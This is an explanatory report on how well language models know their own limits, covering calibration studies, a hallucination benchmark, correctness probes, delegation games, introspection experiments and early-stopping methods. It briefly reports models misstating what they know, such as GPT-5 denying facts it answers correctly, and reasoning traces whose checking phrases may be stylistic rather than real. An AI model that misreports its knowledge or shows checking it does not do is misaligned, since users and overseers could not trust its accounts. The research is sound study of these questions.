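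A model can score above chance on all these tests by estimating how hard questions are for models in general, without any information about its own abilities. If obscure dates are hard for every model, a model that lowers its confidence on obscure dates will have an AUROC above 0.5. Such estimates may be enough for deciding how long to think about a question, but deciding whether to pass it to another model also requires information about how the two models' strengths differ.

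*LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) separates the two kinds of knowledge by comparing 20 models on six benchmarks. On factual questions, the models' confidence largely reflected a shared estimate of how hard each question was. They couldn't predict which questions they would do better or worse on than other models. The results on reasoning tasks were more complicated but led to the same conclusion. Mathematics at first looked like an exception, but the reasoning models had solved the problems while working out how confident to be. Barkan and colleagues prevented this by switching reasoning off.

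Even models' sense of difficulty may be weaker than it looks. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) had models rate how hard exam questions would be for students, then checked whether the ratings predicted the models' own errors. Most AUROCs fell between 0.50 and 0.60, including those of leading models. This is a harsh test, because a model might rate a question as hard for students and correctly expect to get it right itself.

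In the newest evidence, *LLMs don't know who they are* (Variengien, 2026) asked the latest Claude and OpenAI models which model they were, without the hidden instructions that normally tell them. They correctly named their family, such as Claude or ChatGPT, but not their tier or version. Recent models also underestimated their own scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one measure of general ability. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's most capable public model, and Claude Haiku 5.5, from its smallest tier, gave similar estimates.

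Variengien then let the models browse the web and run code to test themselves, but their estimates barely changed. Most of the changes came from models working out how recent their training data was and inferring that they must be newer models. Variengien suggests that the models' estimates of themselves come mainly from training text about earlier models, rather than from the millions of hard tasks they practised during reinforcement learning. These were quick experiments, and a model that misjudges its overall rank could still judge single answers well. But the experiments cover successors of the models that Barkan and colleagues tested, and the error has shifted from overestimating performance on particular tasks in the 2025 models to underestimating overall ability in the late 2026 ones.

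Some models also claim to know less than they do about single facts. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, gave models multiple-choice questions about past American inflation figures, share prices and interest rate decisions. They wanted to find out whether a model can honestly "predict" a past event whose outcome it has read about. GPT-5 got 76% right on the questions that a model couldn't answer by repeating last month's figure, where guessing would give about 27%. But it claimed to know only 38% of the answers in the full set, and it got 61% right when it said it didn't know the fact.

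Llama-3.3-70B made the opposite mistake. Its accuracy fell to chance for facts after mid-2021, but it claimed to know facts from as late as early 2023. GPT-5 is the newer and more capable of the two, but Qian and colleagues didn't test its successors. Choosing the right figure from a list is also easier than recalling it, so GPT-5 may have reached part of its 61% by recognizing figures it could not have recalled. However, it did have real knowledge of some facts it denied knowing, since it was right on 75% of them within the period it had learned about, against 33% for later facts.

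### AA-Omniscience

The most up-to-date comparison across developers comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Its *AA-Omniscience* test, launched on 16 November 2025, contains 6,000 hard factual questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. A model may answer or say that it doesn't know. The company publishes 600 of the questions and keeps the rest private so that developers can't train their models on the answers.

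Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. The index adds a point for each right answer, takes one away for each wrong answer and gives nothing for abstaining. It runs from −100 to 100:

index = % right − % wrong.

The third measure is the "hallucination rate", a name that needs care because the term usually means any false statement by a model. Here it is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model didn't get right:

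hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly right + declined).

Under the index, a model gains from answering only if its chance of being right is above 50%. At launch, all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones, so a program that declined every question would have scored 0 and come fourth. Claude Opus 4.1 came first with a score just above zero. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 26% or 28% (Artificial Analysis gave both figures). Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 were at 48%, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had rates more than three times Haiku's.

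Size helped with knowledge much more clearly than with restraint. Larger open models were more accurate, but Meta's Llama 3.1 405B beat bigger versions of Kimi K2, a Chinese model, on the index because its hallucination rate was 51%, one of the lowest at the time. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 ranked first with a score of 40, seven points ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*, published in The Decoder, reported that the lead came mainly from accuracy and that the model's hallucination rate of 55% was in the middle of the field.

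In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* dropped questions that had become too easy. This lowered most models' scores even though the models themselves had not changed, so scores from before and after the change are not directly comparable. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average, so there is little sign that developers had trained on the public ones.

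The table shows the leading scores from June and from autumn 2026. Each of the three measures can be calculated from the other two, and figures marked "about" were calculated this way. Because the published scores are rounded, the calculated accuracies may be off by a point or two, and Fable 5.1's rate by a little more.

| Model | Version of the test | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
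| Claude Fable 5 | original | about 61% | 55% | 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (maximum effort) | v1.1 | 68% | about 69% | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum effort) | v1.1 | about 65% | 50% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | v1.1 | about 59% | 11% | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high effort) | v1.1 | at most about 48% | 4% | 46 or lower |

The table gives only an upper limit for Gemini 4 Argon's accuracy because its index was outside the top three. In November 2026 Artificial Analysis also reported a hallucination rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort.

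The best index rose from just above 0 to 54 in under a year, even though the questions got harder. Much of this gain came from models knowing more. Anthropic's models, for example, became far more accurate, while their hallucination rates went from 48% for Opus 4.1 to 50% for Opus 5.5 and about 69% for Fable 5.1, which has both the highest accuracy and the highest hallucination rate in the table. As models learn more, the questions they still get wrong also change, and those that remain may be the ones where errors are hardest to notice.

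A hallucination rate alone is a poor measure of self-knowledge. Suppose two models each get 60 out of 100 questions right. The first guesses wrongly on the other 40, while the second guesses wrongly on four and declines 36. Their hallucination rates are 100% and 10%, and their indexes are 20 and 56. The second model is more useful if wrong answers do harm. But a model could get a rate of 0% by declining every question, which requires no self-knowledge.

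Declining at random also lowers the rate. If the first model randomly declined half of all the questions, it would give about 30 right answers and 20 wrong ones. Its hallucination rate would fall from 100% to 20 ÷ 70, or 29%, without any self-judgement. Its score on the index would get worse, falling from 20 to 10. But if a model is wrong more often than right, declining at random improves its index score too.

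So the rate mixes monitoring with willingness to answer, and one can change without the other within the same model. GPT-5 guessed on most of the questions it couldn't answer in the first AA-Omniscience table, yet Qian and colleagues found that it denied knowing many facts it could pick out correctly. The question's wording and the answer choices seem to affect how readily a model admits ignorance. Similarly, Claude Sonnet 3.5 earned more by declining more work, while its ability to tell which tasks it could do stayed the same.

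### Comparing models of similar ability

Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon show how much one can infer from a pair of strong models. Out of 100 questions, Opus gives about 65 right answers and 17 wrong ones, and Carbon gives about 59 right and 5 wrong. Carbon therefore answers 18 fewer questions fully, at a cost of six right answers and a saving of 12 wrong ones. (Partly right answers count among those 18.)

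Suppose the two models know the same things. If Opus withheld 18 of its answers at random, it would lose about 14 right ones and avoid only four wrong ones. Carbon does much better than that, so it must have some ability to tell which answers are unreliable. But Opus may be equally good at this and just be more willing to answer when it is unsure. If its developers told it to decline whenever it was less than 50% sure, it might match Carbon with no better monitoring. The two may also know different things, in which case even the comparison with withholding answers at random isn't valid.

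Differences like this support one part of Herd's argument. If two models are about equally capable and one gives less than a third as many wrong answers, something developers do besides raising ability must affect how a model handles its own uncertainty. At least one of the developers therefore has room to improve. The trend among Claude models in Barkan and colleagues' first experiment suggests the same, since the GPT and Llama families didn't show it, but it rests on a handful of models.

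The comparisons don't show what that something is. Google may have rewarded its models for abstaining during training, changed the data, or done several things at once. The models also differ in how much they reason before answering, which depends on the effort settings Artificial Analysis uses to test them. Comparing two models from the same developer doesn't help much. Gemini 4 Argon has a lower rate than Carbon, but it is also less accurate, and the lower rate may come from extra caution.

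Pairs of models that share their pretraining give firmer evidence about training choices, but the pairs on record are all small open models. The two Llama-3 versions show that post-training can make a model's confidence more or less informative, depending on the subject and the temperature. Park and colleagues' models show that training aimed at self-knowledge can outweigh a difference in size. For the leading commercial models, outsiders could at least separate monitoring from willingness to answer by making each model answer every question, collecting its confidence and comparing AUROCs at similar accuracy. Only the developers can train two versions of the same large model that differ in a single respect.

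## Probes, games and human comparisons: what a fixed model knows but does not use

Laboratory experiments come closer than comparisons between finished models to settling whether a model could do better with the weights it already has. They keep the weights fixed and look for self-knowledge that the model doesn't act on. Sometimes this mismatch is visible in the reasoning text. On AbstentionBench, which includes many unanswerable questions, some models wrote that they were unsure and then gave a confident answer. In most cases, researchers have to examine a model's internal activity to find it, or give the model a task that rewards self-knowledge.

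A model can contain information about whether an answer is right without being able to use it. A developer may still be able to use separate software to read that information and stop the model at the right moment. If the model can use the information but usually doesn't, a better prompt or a little training may be enough to get it to do so.

### How a correctness probe works

As a language model processes a token, each of its layers (successive stages of calculation) produces a long list of numbers called the hidden state. A probe is a small classifier trained to estimate something from those numbers, in this case the chance that an answer is right. Training the probe doesn't change the language model.

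In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built probes for six open reasoning models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Five were versions of Llama and Qwen trained on reasoning written by a larger model, DeepSeek-R1. The sixth, QwQ-32B, learned to reason through reinforcement learning.

The researchers gave each model up to 1,000 training problems per subject. They split its reasoning wherever a word such as "wait" or "alternatively" suggested a new attempt, then joined pieces where necessary so that each contained one intermediate answer. At the end of each piece, they saved the hidden state from the model's last layer. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, compared each intermediate answer with the known solution and labelled it right or wrong. The researchers then trained the probe to predict this label from the hidden state.

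In its simplest form, the probe calculates

p = σ(w · h + b),

where h is the hidden state, w is a list of learned weights, one for each number in h, b is a constant, and σ converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. Many of the probes that worked best were this simple, so the information wasn't deeply buried.

On new problems from the same collection, the probes' AUROC was generally above 0.7. The best result, above 0.9, was for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on the AIME, a hard mathematics competition for American school students. But that test contained only 104 intermediate answers to 25 problems. In most cases the probes were also well calibrated, with average errors of about 10 percentage points or less.

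Some information about whether an answer will be right is present before the model has written it. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH, a set of competition problems, the probe's accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way through a piece of reasoning and 79% at the end. But about 77% of that model's intermediate answers were right, so a probe that always predicted "right" would score about as well. The AUROC of 0.84 at the end is better evidence that the probe can tell right answers from wrong ones.

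A probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has no training in long reasoning, did much worse. This seems to conflict with the digit-puzzle experiments, in which long reasoning made it harder to tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. But those experiments measured the confidence a model expressed, whereas a probe reads the model's internal activity. Reasoning training could strengthen the internal signal while making the final answer look almost certain every time, but the tasks and models differ too much to be sure.

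### How well the probes transfer

The probes did worse when Zhang and colleagues tested them on a different collection of problems. The table shows AUROCs for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. GSM8K contains school arithmetic problems, and KnowLogic contains logic puzzles.

| Probe trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
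| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

A probe trained on either of the two easier mathematics collections worked almost as well on the other. But the arithmetic probe was barely better than chance on logic puzzles. Even the probe trained on logic puzzles reached only 0.67 on them.

The logic probe ranked mathematics answers fairly well, but its confidence was off by 17 to 31 percentage points on average. A developer who used it to stop the model at 90% confidence would not know the actual chance of success. Correcting this would take a set of marked answers in the new subject, which is easy to get for arithmetic but much harder for legal advice or essay writing. The experiments used only problems whose answers a program could check.

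### Stopping when the probe signals success

Zhang and colleagues then used a probe to decide when the 8-billion-parameter Llama model should stop. They went through its reasoning on the MATH test of about 500 problems and accepted the first intermediate answer whose estimated probability of being correct passed a threshold.

| Stopping rule | Accuracy | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| Let the model finish | 88.6% | none |
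| Stop at 90% confidence | 88.6% | 19% |
| Stop at 85% confidence | 88.2% | about 24% |

The last two rows differ by about two problems. The researchers also tried stopping the model after a fixed number of intermediate answers, regardless of the probe's output. At similar token use, accuracy was about 82.5% under this rule and 87.4% with the probe, because stopping was better timed with the probe.

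So about a fifth of this model's tokens on this test were unnecessary, and its hidden states contained enough information to identify them. Herd counts such findings among the strongest signs that easy gains are available. The saving is much smaller than the maximum that Guan and colleagues calculated for other models and a wider range of questions.

Part of the shortfall arises because the probe estimates whether the current answer is right, not whether more work would help. It can therefore be used to stop a model that has already succeeded, but not to identify a hopeless problem. This limitation matters little on MATH, where the model usually succeeds. On AIME problems, only 35% of the same model's intermediate answers were right, so there would be fewer chances to stop early.

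The saving may also be harder to achieve in practice. The researchers cut down finished attempts in which Gemini had already helped to find the intermediate answers. A live system would have to detect those answers itself, while the model was still working. The models studied are small by current standards and date from early 2025, and newer ones may waste fewer tokens.

### What a probe leaves open

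A probe learns from thousands of answers that someone has already marked, but the language model doesn't have those marked answers when it answers a new question. The probe may therefore find a pattern that the model's later calculations don't use.

A probe may also detect something that only correlates with being right. Suppose a model usually gets short sums right and long ones wrong. A probe that detected only the length of the sum would have a good AUROC, even if nothing in the model represented "this answer is correct". The AUROCs above combine answers to many questions, so differences in difficulty could account for part of them. The weak transfer from arithmetic to logic also suggests that some of what the probes detect is specific to a subject.

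One way to test whether a model uses a signal is to change the signal and see whether the model's behaviour changes. If strengthening the pattern that the probe reads as "right" made the model stop sooner, the pattern would probably influence its decision to stop. In the stopping experiment, the probe determined when to stop, so the result shows what outside software can do with the information but not what the model can do with it.

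### The delegation game

Researchers can also watch what a model does when its success depends on knowing its own limits. Psychologists do this with animals, which can't report their confidence but can skip a trial when they are unsure. Ackerman adapted this method in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, because a language model's reports about itself may only imitate how people write about themselves.

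In the delegation game, a model first sees how it and a simulated teammate answered Ackerman's 50 practice questions, with the teammate's answers marked right or wrong. The model then answers each new question itself or passes it to the teammate. The aim is for the pair to get as many questions right as possible.

Suppose a model gets 50% of the questions right, and its teammate gets 60% right on any set of questions the model passes to it. Without any self-knowledge, the model does best by passing every question to the teammate, for a team score of 60%. If it could predict exactly which questions it would get right, it could keep those and pass on the rest, for a team score of 50% + 0.6 × 50% = 80%.

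Ackerman tested 17 models on 447 difficult science questions and 500 factual ones, with multiple-choice and short-answer versions of each set. The models had answered all the questions before the game, so Ackerman could check whether they later passed on the ones they had got wrong.

Models might do well just by passing on questions that look hard for anyone. Ackerman therefore used partial correlations, which measure how closely two things are related after allowing for other factors. The factors included the subject, the type of answer, the length of the question and, for the science questions, people's ratings of their difficulty. For models whose token probabilities were available, Ackerman also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

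After these adjustments, the correlation between getting a question right beforehand and choosing to answer it was at most 0.3. Earlier success therefore accounted for at most about 9% (0.3 squared) of the remaining variation in a model's choices. Many models showed some effect, and newer ones tended to show more, but few showed it on all four sets of questions.

A low figure could mean that a model had little information about its own correctness or that it ignored the information it had. To distinguish these possibilities, Ackerman replaced correctness with entropy, a measure of how widely a model had spread its probability over the possible answers beforehand. Entropy is low if the model gives one option 97% and highest if it gives each of the four options 25%. The correlation between entropy and the choice to delegate reached nearly 0.5 for the best model, which means entropy accounted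 for about 25% of the remaining variation.

This is the best evidence here that models use a signal of their own uncertainty, but only partly. The signal was also rather weak. The probability of a model's top answer had an AUROC between 0.5 and 0.75, so even a model that followed it perfectly would have made many bad choices. Models in reasoning mode did worse on the entropy measure because they put almost all their probability on one answer, which left little variation to measure.

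The gap between what models know and what they use may be smaller than it looks. When models kept a multiple-choice or short-answer question, their answer differed from their earlier one nearly 30% of the time, so their uncertainty during the game may have differed from what Ackerman had measured. Even with these cases left out, newer models still had an advantage, though a weaker one.

### Why the models delegated badly

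Some models were reluctant to delegate even when the teammate had answered every practice question correctly. OpenAI's models almost always leaned towards answering. Ackerman suggests that this habit comes from post-training and may explain GPT-5's mediocre results. Such a habit is a fault in control, which a developer could correct without improving the model's self-knowledge.

The models also relied on misleading features of the questions. Nearly 30% of the features that significantly predicted delegation were associated with higher accuracy, so the models were delegating types of questions they were relatively good at. Several delegated more when the answer was a number, although they did better than average on those questions.

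As a result, most teams scored well below what the better member would have achieved alone. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5's team scored higher than either member would have alone, by 5.4 percentage points on the multiple-choice science questions and 8.6 on the short-answer factual ones. The same model had also gained from declining work in the experiment by Barkan and colleagues.

Ackerman's other game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The model sees a question it has answered before, without its earlier answer, and learns that the answer was wrong. It should then give a different one. Because any change of wording can alter a model's answer, Ackerman compared the result with a neutral version in which the earlier answer had merely been "lost in transmission". The score is

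(share changed in the game − share changed in the neutral version) ÷ (1 − share changed in the neutral version).

A model that changes 60% of its answers in the game and 20% in the neutral version scores 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5, which is about what the best models scored. A model could also raise its score by picking an implausible answer or answering more randomly. Among the models whose token probabilities Ackerman could examine, only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini had results on both multiple-choice sets that these strategies couldn't explain.

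All three belong to the OpenAI family that delegated too little, so anticipating an answer and knowing when to let someone else answer seem to be separate skills.

### Concept injection

In both games, researchers have to infer what information the model had, but in concept injection they put it there themselves. They take a pattern of internal activity that represents some concept, add it to the model's activity while it works on unrelated text, and test whether the model detects the change. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic ran the best-known of these experiments in 2025.

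Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, but they identified the added concept at most 20% of the time, according to *LLMs show a "highly unreliable" capacity to describe their own internal processes*, a press report on the experiments. In a similar test that asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, Opus 4.1 succeeded 42% of the time. The effect disappeared if the researchers added the concept in too early or too late a layer. A model may therefore be unable to report information that it certainly contains, depending on which layer the information is in.

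*Can AI systems introspect?* also points out that the models knew an injection might happen, which made the task easier than noticing a disturbance without warning. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues (2026) raise the opposite concern, that models may detect something but not report it, even though the probabilities of the words they didn't write still show a trace of it. Their reports would then understate what they had detected.

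It is also hard to tell whether a model's correct report about itself comes from introspection. Song, Lederman and colleagues propose in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that a model introspects only if it learns about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could with the same amount of computation or less. When they asked models about their own temperature setting, the models could appear to introspect under a looser definition but failed this test. For example, a model might infer that its temperature is high from erratic text in its output, but any reader could make the same inference.

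The stricter test matters more for theories of introspection than for efficiency. A developer who wants a model to stop at the right time needs an estimate that is accurate and takes little compute, whether it comes from the model's knowledge of its internal states or from rereading its work. Noticing an injected concept is also very different from noticing a mistake in a calculation, so these experiments provide little evidence about how much compute a model could save.

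### People thinking aloud

Herd based much of his case for unused capacity on a comparison with people. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Kargupta, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared about 192,000 reasoning traces from 18 models that worked with text, images or sound with recordings of people thinking aloud while solving problems. It looked for 28 elements of reasoning drawn from cognitive science, five of them metacognitive.

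The first version of the paper, from November 2025, used 54 human traces. It reported that models fell back on rigid step-by-step reasoning when problems had little structure, and often repeated checks. In one example, the problem was whether dominoes can cover a chessboard with two opposite corners removed. One person saw that the missing corners are the same colour, while every domino covers one black and one white square. That person used 166 tokens, and DeepSeek-R1 used 7,632.

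Herd inferred from this version that people spend much more time thinking about their own thinking than models do, and that models have useful habits they don't apply unless prompted. He thought this strongly suggested an "overhang", meaning existing ability that could be exploited.

A later, heavily revised version of the paper includes 1,346 human traces and a set of 30 problems that both people and models solved. The new results support only part of Herd's reading. The table gives average scores on those 30 problems, adjusted for trace length. A score of 0 means that an element was absent, and 2 means that it was fully present.

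| Element | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation (judging whether the reasoning as a whole is on track) | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| Verification (checking a particular step) | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| Choosing a strategy | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Managing goals | 0.79 | 1.21 |
| Self-awareness (judging one's own knowledge and ability) | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Awareness of the situation | 0.62 | 0.51 |

Models evaluated their progress more than people did, at least in what they wrote. People were ahead on only the last two elements.

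People and models differ more clearly when problems are less structured. A well-structured problem, such as a calculation, has a known procedure and a checkable answer, while an ill-structured one, such as designing a healthcare reform, has neither. Both people and models used fewer elements on ill-structured problems, and the drop was larger for people (41%) than for models (26%). But people checked their reasoning about as much as on well-structured ones and paid more attention to their goals and limits, while models did less of all of these.

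Kargupta and colleagues conclude that people manage their thinking more as uncertainty increases, while models' self-management depends on whether they can verify the answer. Training plausibly explains the difference, since developers train reasoning models largely on problems that a program can grade. This narrows Herd's point, because the models do plenty of checking, but much less on problems where no one has rewarded them for it.

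It is uncertain whether more checking would help there. Models' correct traces scored 1.06 for evaluation and their incorrect ones 0.46. This may be because evaluation leads to right answers, or because the problems that are easy to check are also the ones models tend to get right.

### Can spoken and written thought be compared?

People who think aloud often leave out steps they have practised many times. Someone may silently check a sum in half a second, for example, and the recording won't show it. A language model has to write down much of its reasoning to build on it. Kargupta and colleagues accept that this difference may explain why most elements appear more often in model traces, and argue that it makes the two exceptions more notable.

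Written reasoning is also imperfect evidence, because a model's trace may not reflect the calculation that produced its answer. Phrases like "let me double-check" can be purely stylistic and have no effect on what follows, so counting them only measures how often a model appears to monitor itself.

The published averages for correct and incorrect traces imply that about 38% of the human traces in the comparison reached the right answer, against about 79% of the model traces. So copying these people's habits wouldn't necessarily improve a model.

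Comparing each group with itself avoids some of these difficulties, so the drop in models' checking on ill-structured problems is more convincing than any difference between the groups' totals. Some difficulties remain, because people may leave more unsaid when a procedure is familiar, which would hide some of their checking on well-structured problems.

### Telling models how to approach a problem

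In the same paper, Kargupta and colleagues tested whether models do better when told how to organise their thinking. They worked out which sequence of elements was associated with success on each type of problem. Successful traces tended to begin by picking out the relevant features, whereas models most often started on a solution immediately. Claude Sonnet 4.5 turned each successful sequence into written instructions, which the researchers placed before the problem.

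The study tested 15 open models on 11 types of problem, with 50 problems of each type. Half were problems the model had originally solved and half were problems it had failed, so the test could detect harm as well as improvement.

| Models, grouped by their accuracy without instructions | Change in accuracy, all problems | Change on ill-structured problems |
|---|---|---|
| Five most accurate | +5.3 points | +9.7 points |
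| Five in the middle | +1.0 | +2.7 |
| Five least accurate | −3.6 | +0.8 |
| All 15 | +0.9 | +4.4 |

Eleven models improved and four got worse. The largest gain was 9.1 points, for Olmo-3-32B-Think, and the largest loss was 13.1 points, for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Kargupta and colleagues suggest that following a plan while solving a problem is itself demanding, and that the distraction hurts weaker models more than the plan helps them. Even the strongest group had mixed results, with accuracy rising by 18.8 points on dilemmas but falling by 4 points on logic problems.

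The gains for stronger models are good evidence of unused ability, since the weights stayed the same and the instructions didn't contain the answers. But they don't yet meet the test for going beyond scaling, because they are gains in accuracy, and some may come from extra tokens if the instructions also made the models write more. Another language model, GPT-4.1, graded the answers, and its judgement is less reliable on dilemmas than on arithmetic.

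The researchers also did the part of metacognition that the models seemed to lack, by identifying the type of problem and choosing the strategy. The model only had to carry it out. A capable model that improves under these conditions has the skills the strategy requires, but to get the same benefit on its own, it would also have to recognise the type of problem and choose the strategy.

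## Experiments that add control from outside the model

Other researchers have automated the choices that Kargupta and colleagues made for their models. Without changing a reasoning model's weights, their software, sometimes with a second model, decides how much the reasoning model should reason, when it should stop or which step it should redo.

### Two meanings of efficiency

Papers on these methods use "efficiency" to mean either the same accuracy with less computing or more accuracy from the same model, often with more computing. Suppose a model gets 80% of questions right using 5,000 tokens each. One method keeps accuracy at 80% with 3,500 tokens per question, which cuts the cost by 30%. Another raises accuracy to 85% but uses 50,000 tokens per question, at ten times the original cost.

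Success of one kind isn't evidence for the other, because knowing when to stop and being able to repair a mistake are different skills.

### A second model that plans and supervises

*Meta-R1* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate model for each of Nelson and Narens's two levels. A reasoning model with 14 or 32 billion parameters works on the problem, and a smaller model with 1.5 or 3 billion supervises it.

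Before the reasoning starts, the small model lists the given information, the goal and any constraints. It also rates the problem as easy, medium or difficult. The software uses the rating to set a length limit and pick one of three strategies: full step-by-step reasoning, terse notes or no written reasoning.

While the reasoning model works, the software counts certain words in every five paragraphs. If words such as "therefore" and "solve" make up more than 0.6% of the text, the small model checks for factual mistakes, such as a wrong sum or a misused theorem. If words such as "wait" and "maybe" exceed 0.3%, it checks for loops, lack of progress and needless changes of method. When it finds a fault, it writes advice, which the software inserts into the reasoning model's text. Once the reasoning model reaches its limit, the software ends the reasoning and makes the model answer.

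The table shows averages over three mathematics tests: GSM8K, MATH-500 (500 problems from MATH) and the 2024 AIME.

| Reasoning model | Supervisor | Accuracy | Tokens per problem | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters | none | 84.0% | 5,691 | – |
| 14 billion | 1.5 billion | 85.7% | 3,831 | 33% |
| 14 billion | 3 billion | 87.0% | 3,941 | 31% |
| 32 billion | none | 87.4% | 4,588 | – |
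| 32 billion | 1.5 billion | 88.2% | 3,302 | 28% |
| 32 billion | 3 billion | 89.5% | 3,478 | 24% |

According to the paper's abstract, token use fell "to" 15.7–32.7% of the original, a much larger saving than these results support. The accuracy gains are also less reliable than they look. The AIME has only 30 problems but counts for a third of the average, and accuracy on the two larger tests rose by 0.5 to 2 points.

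Dong and colleagues then removed one stage at a time from the version with the 14-billion-parameter model and the smaller supervisor. Without the checks during reasoning, accuracy fell from 95.9% to 94.5% on GSM8K and from 94.5% to 93.8% on MATH-500, and token use fell slightly. The overall reduction in token use therefore came from the planning and the length limit. A fixed limit for every problem might have achieved part of that reduction, but Dong and colleagues didn't include one in their comparison.

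The results table also gives a single token count, without separating the supervisor's tokens. Each token from a 1.5-billion-parameter model takes about a ninth as much computing as one from a 14-billion-parameter model, so this overhead may be small. With the smaller reasoning model, replacing the 3-billion-parameter supervisor with a 14-billion-parameter one wasn't worthwhile, because it used 18.6% more tokens and raised accuracy by only 0.1 points.

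Dong and colleagues also combine accuracy A and token use L into one efficiency score,

A ÷ √(1 + L/16,384).

The score penalises length only lightly. An accuracy of 87.5% with 8,000 tokens scores the same as 80% with 4,000, so a higher score alone doesn't show whether a method improved accuracy or used fewer tokens.

### Stopping at signs of reflection

*First Try Matters* (2025) reports that when reasoning models reflect on an answer, they mostly confirm it. The start of reflection is therefore a good point to check whether the model could stop.

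Xiang, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *When Is Thinking Enough?* on three Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. They first made the largest model answer after every sentence of its reasoning, to find the earliest point at which it could answer correctly. Words such as "wait", "alternatively" and "but let me check" often came soon after that point.

Their software watches for these words. When one appears, it copies the question and the reasoning so far into a fresh prompt and asks the same model to rate, from 0 to 100, its confidence that the reasoning is enough to solve the problem. If the score is 100, the software ends the reasoning and the model answers. Otherwise the model resumes its reasoning, and the software waits at least 64 tokens before checking again. Unlike the probes in the earlier experiments, this method needs no access to hidden states and no set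 of marked answers.

The table gives averages for the 14-billion-parameter model on five tests of mathematics and science.

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reasoning | 84.4% | 5,761 |
| Prompt to skip the reasoning | 73.6% | 1,302 |
| Blocking words such as "wait" | 83.2% | 4,584 |
| Stopping on confidence in a trial answer | 83.0% | 4,367 |
| Asking whether the reasoning is enough | 84.8% | 3,748 |

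The last method cut token use by 35%. It cut 32% for the smallest model, which lost 0.9 points of accuracy, and 29% for the largest, which lost 0.1. On programming problems, it shortened the two smaller models' reasoning by more than half, with little loss of accuracy.

The way the software prompts a model to judge its own reasoning affects the results. On MATH-500, the 14-billion-parameter model used 2,247 tokens and got 95.0% right when it scored a copy of its reasoning, but used 3,254 tokens and got 94.2% right when it had to give the score in the middle of its reasoning. The model and the kind of reasoning it judged were the same in both cases, so its ability to judge its work depended partly on whether the prompt presented that work as someone else's.

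This experiment comes closest to what Herd has in mind, since the model stops based on its own judgement and the saving doesn't depend on a larger model. However, Xiang and colleagues compared thresholds and checking intervals on MATH-500, one of their five tests, so their MATH-500 result may be slightly too favourable.

### Comparisons with a token limit or a shorter prompt

Many papers compare early stopping only with letting the model finish. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) also compares it with giving every question the same token budget, using four open models and five tests. On one workload, a learned stopping rule saved 17.0 percentage points more than the fixed budget did. On another, the rule looked useful compared with full reasoning but saved no more than the fixed budget.

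*TRACES* (2026) describes a method that labels the steps of a model's reasoning and uses the labels to decide when to stop. The method closely matched a plain token limit but did not beat it. The researchers had set that limit using the average number of tokens each model needed on each set of problems. A company receiving a mixture of new questions may not know that average, so an adaptive rule that can do as well without it would be useful.

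Xiang and colleagues made both comparisons. On MATH-500, they limited the model to between 2,000 and 16,000 tokens, with and without their check. The check shortened the reasoning at every limit and improved accuracy at all but the highest. The low limits may have favoured the check, though, if attempts without it ran out of tokens before giving an answer. The researchers also tried two prompts that ask for shorter reasoning, using four of the five tests. A prompt containing an estimated token budget shortened the reasoning by only 4%. One asking for terse notes shortened it by 59%, but accuracy fell from 88.7% to 71.1%.

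Simpler signs that a model has finished reasoning are less reliable on hard problems. *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning* (2025) tested stopping a model once its answer stayed the same. This saved tokens without reducing accuracy on simple factual questions and school arithmetic, but the results were less stable on competition mathematics and graduate-level science. A model can keep giving the same wrong answer before it finds its mistake, and *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) argues that a repeated answer is not a safe reason to stop.

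### Counting the overhead

Checks use tokens too. If full reasoning takes B tokens, and a rule stops the model after s tokens and spends p tokens on checks, the net saving is

(B − s − p) ÷ B.

Under one schedule in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, the model writes a trial answer of up to 32 tokens after every 64 tokens of reasoning. If a rule using this schedule stops a 10,000-token attempt at 6,000, the model may also have written 93 trial answers totaling 2,976 tokens, which would reduce the saving from 40% to about 10%. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a similar count that includes reasoning, temporary answers, checks and the final answer.

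Even these counts leave out the computing needed to reread the reasoning at each check, which response time includes. On MATH-500, Xiang and colleagues' method shortened the 14-billion-parameter model's reasoning by 50% and its response time by 39%. On another competition test, the reductions were 39% and 25%. The rival method that stops when the model is confident in a trial answer also saved tokens, but it slowed responses from 3.1 to 4.2 seconds on MATH-500. Part of the delay came from software that waited for a whole batch of attempts before checking any.

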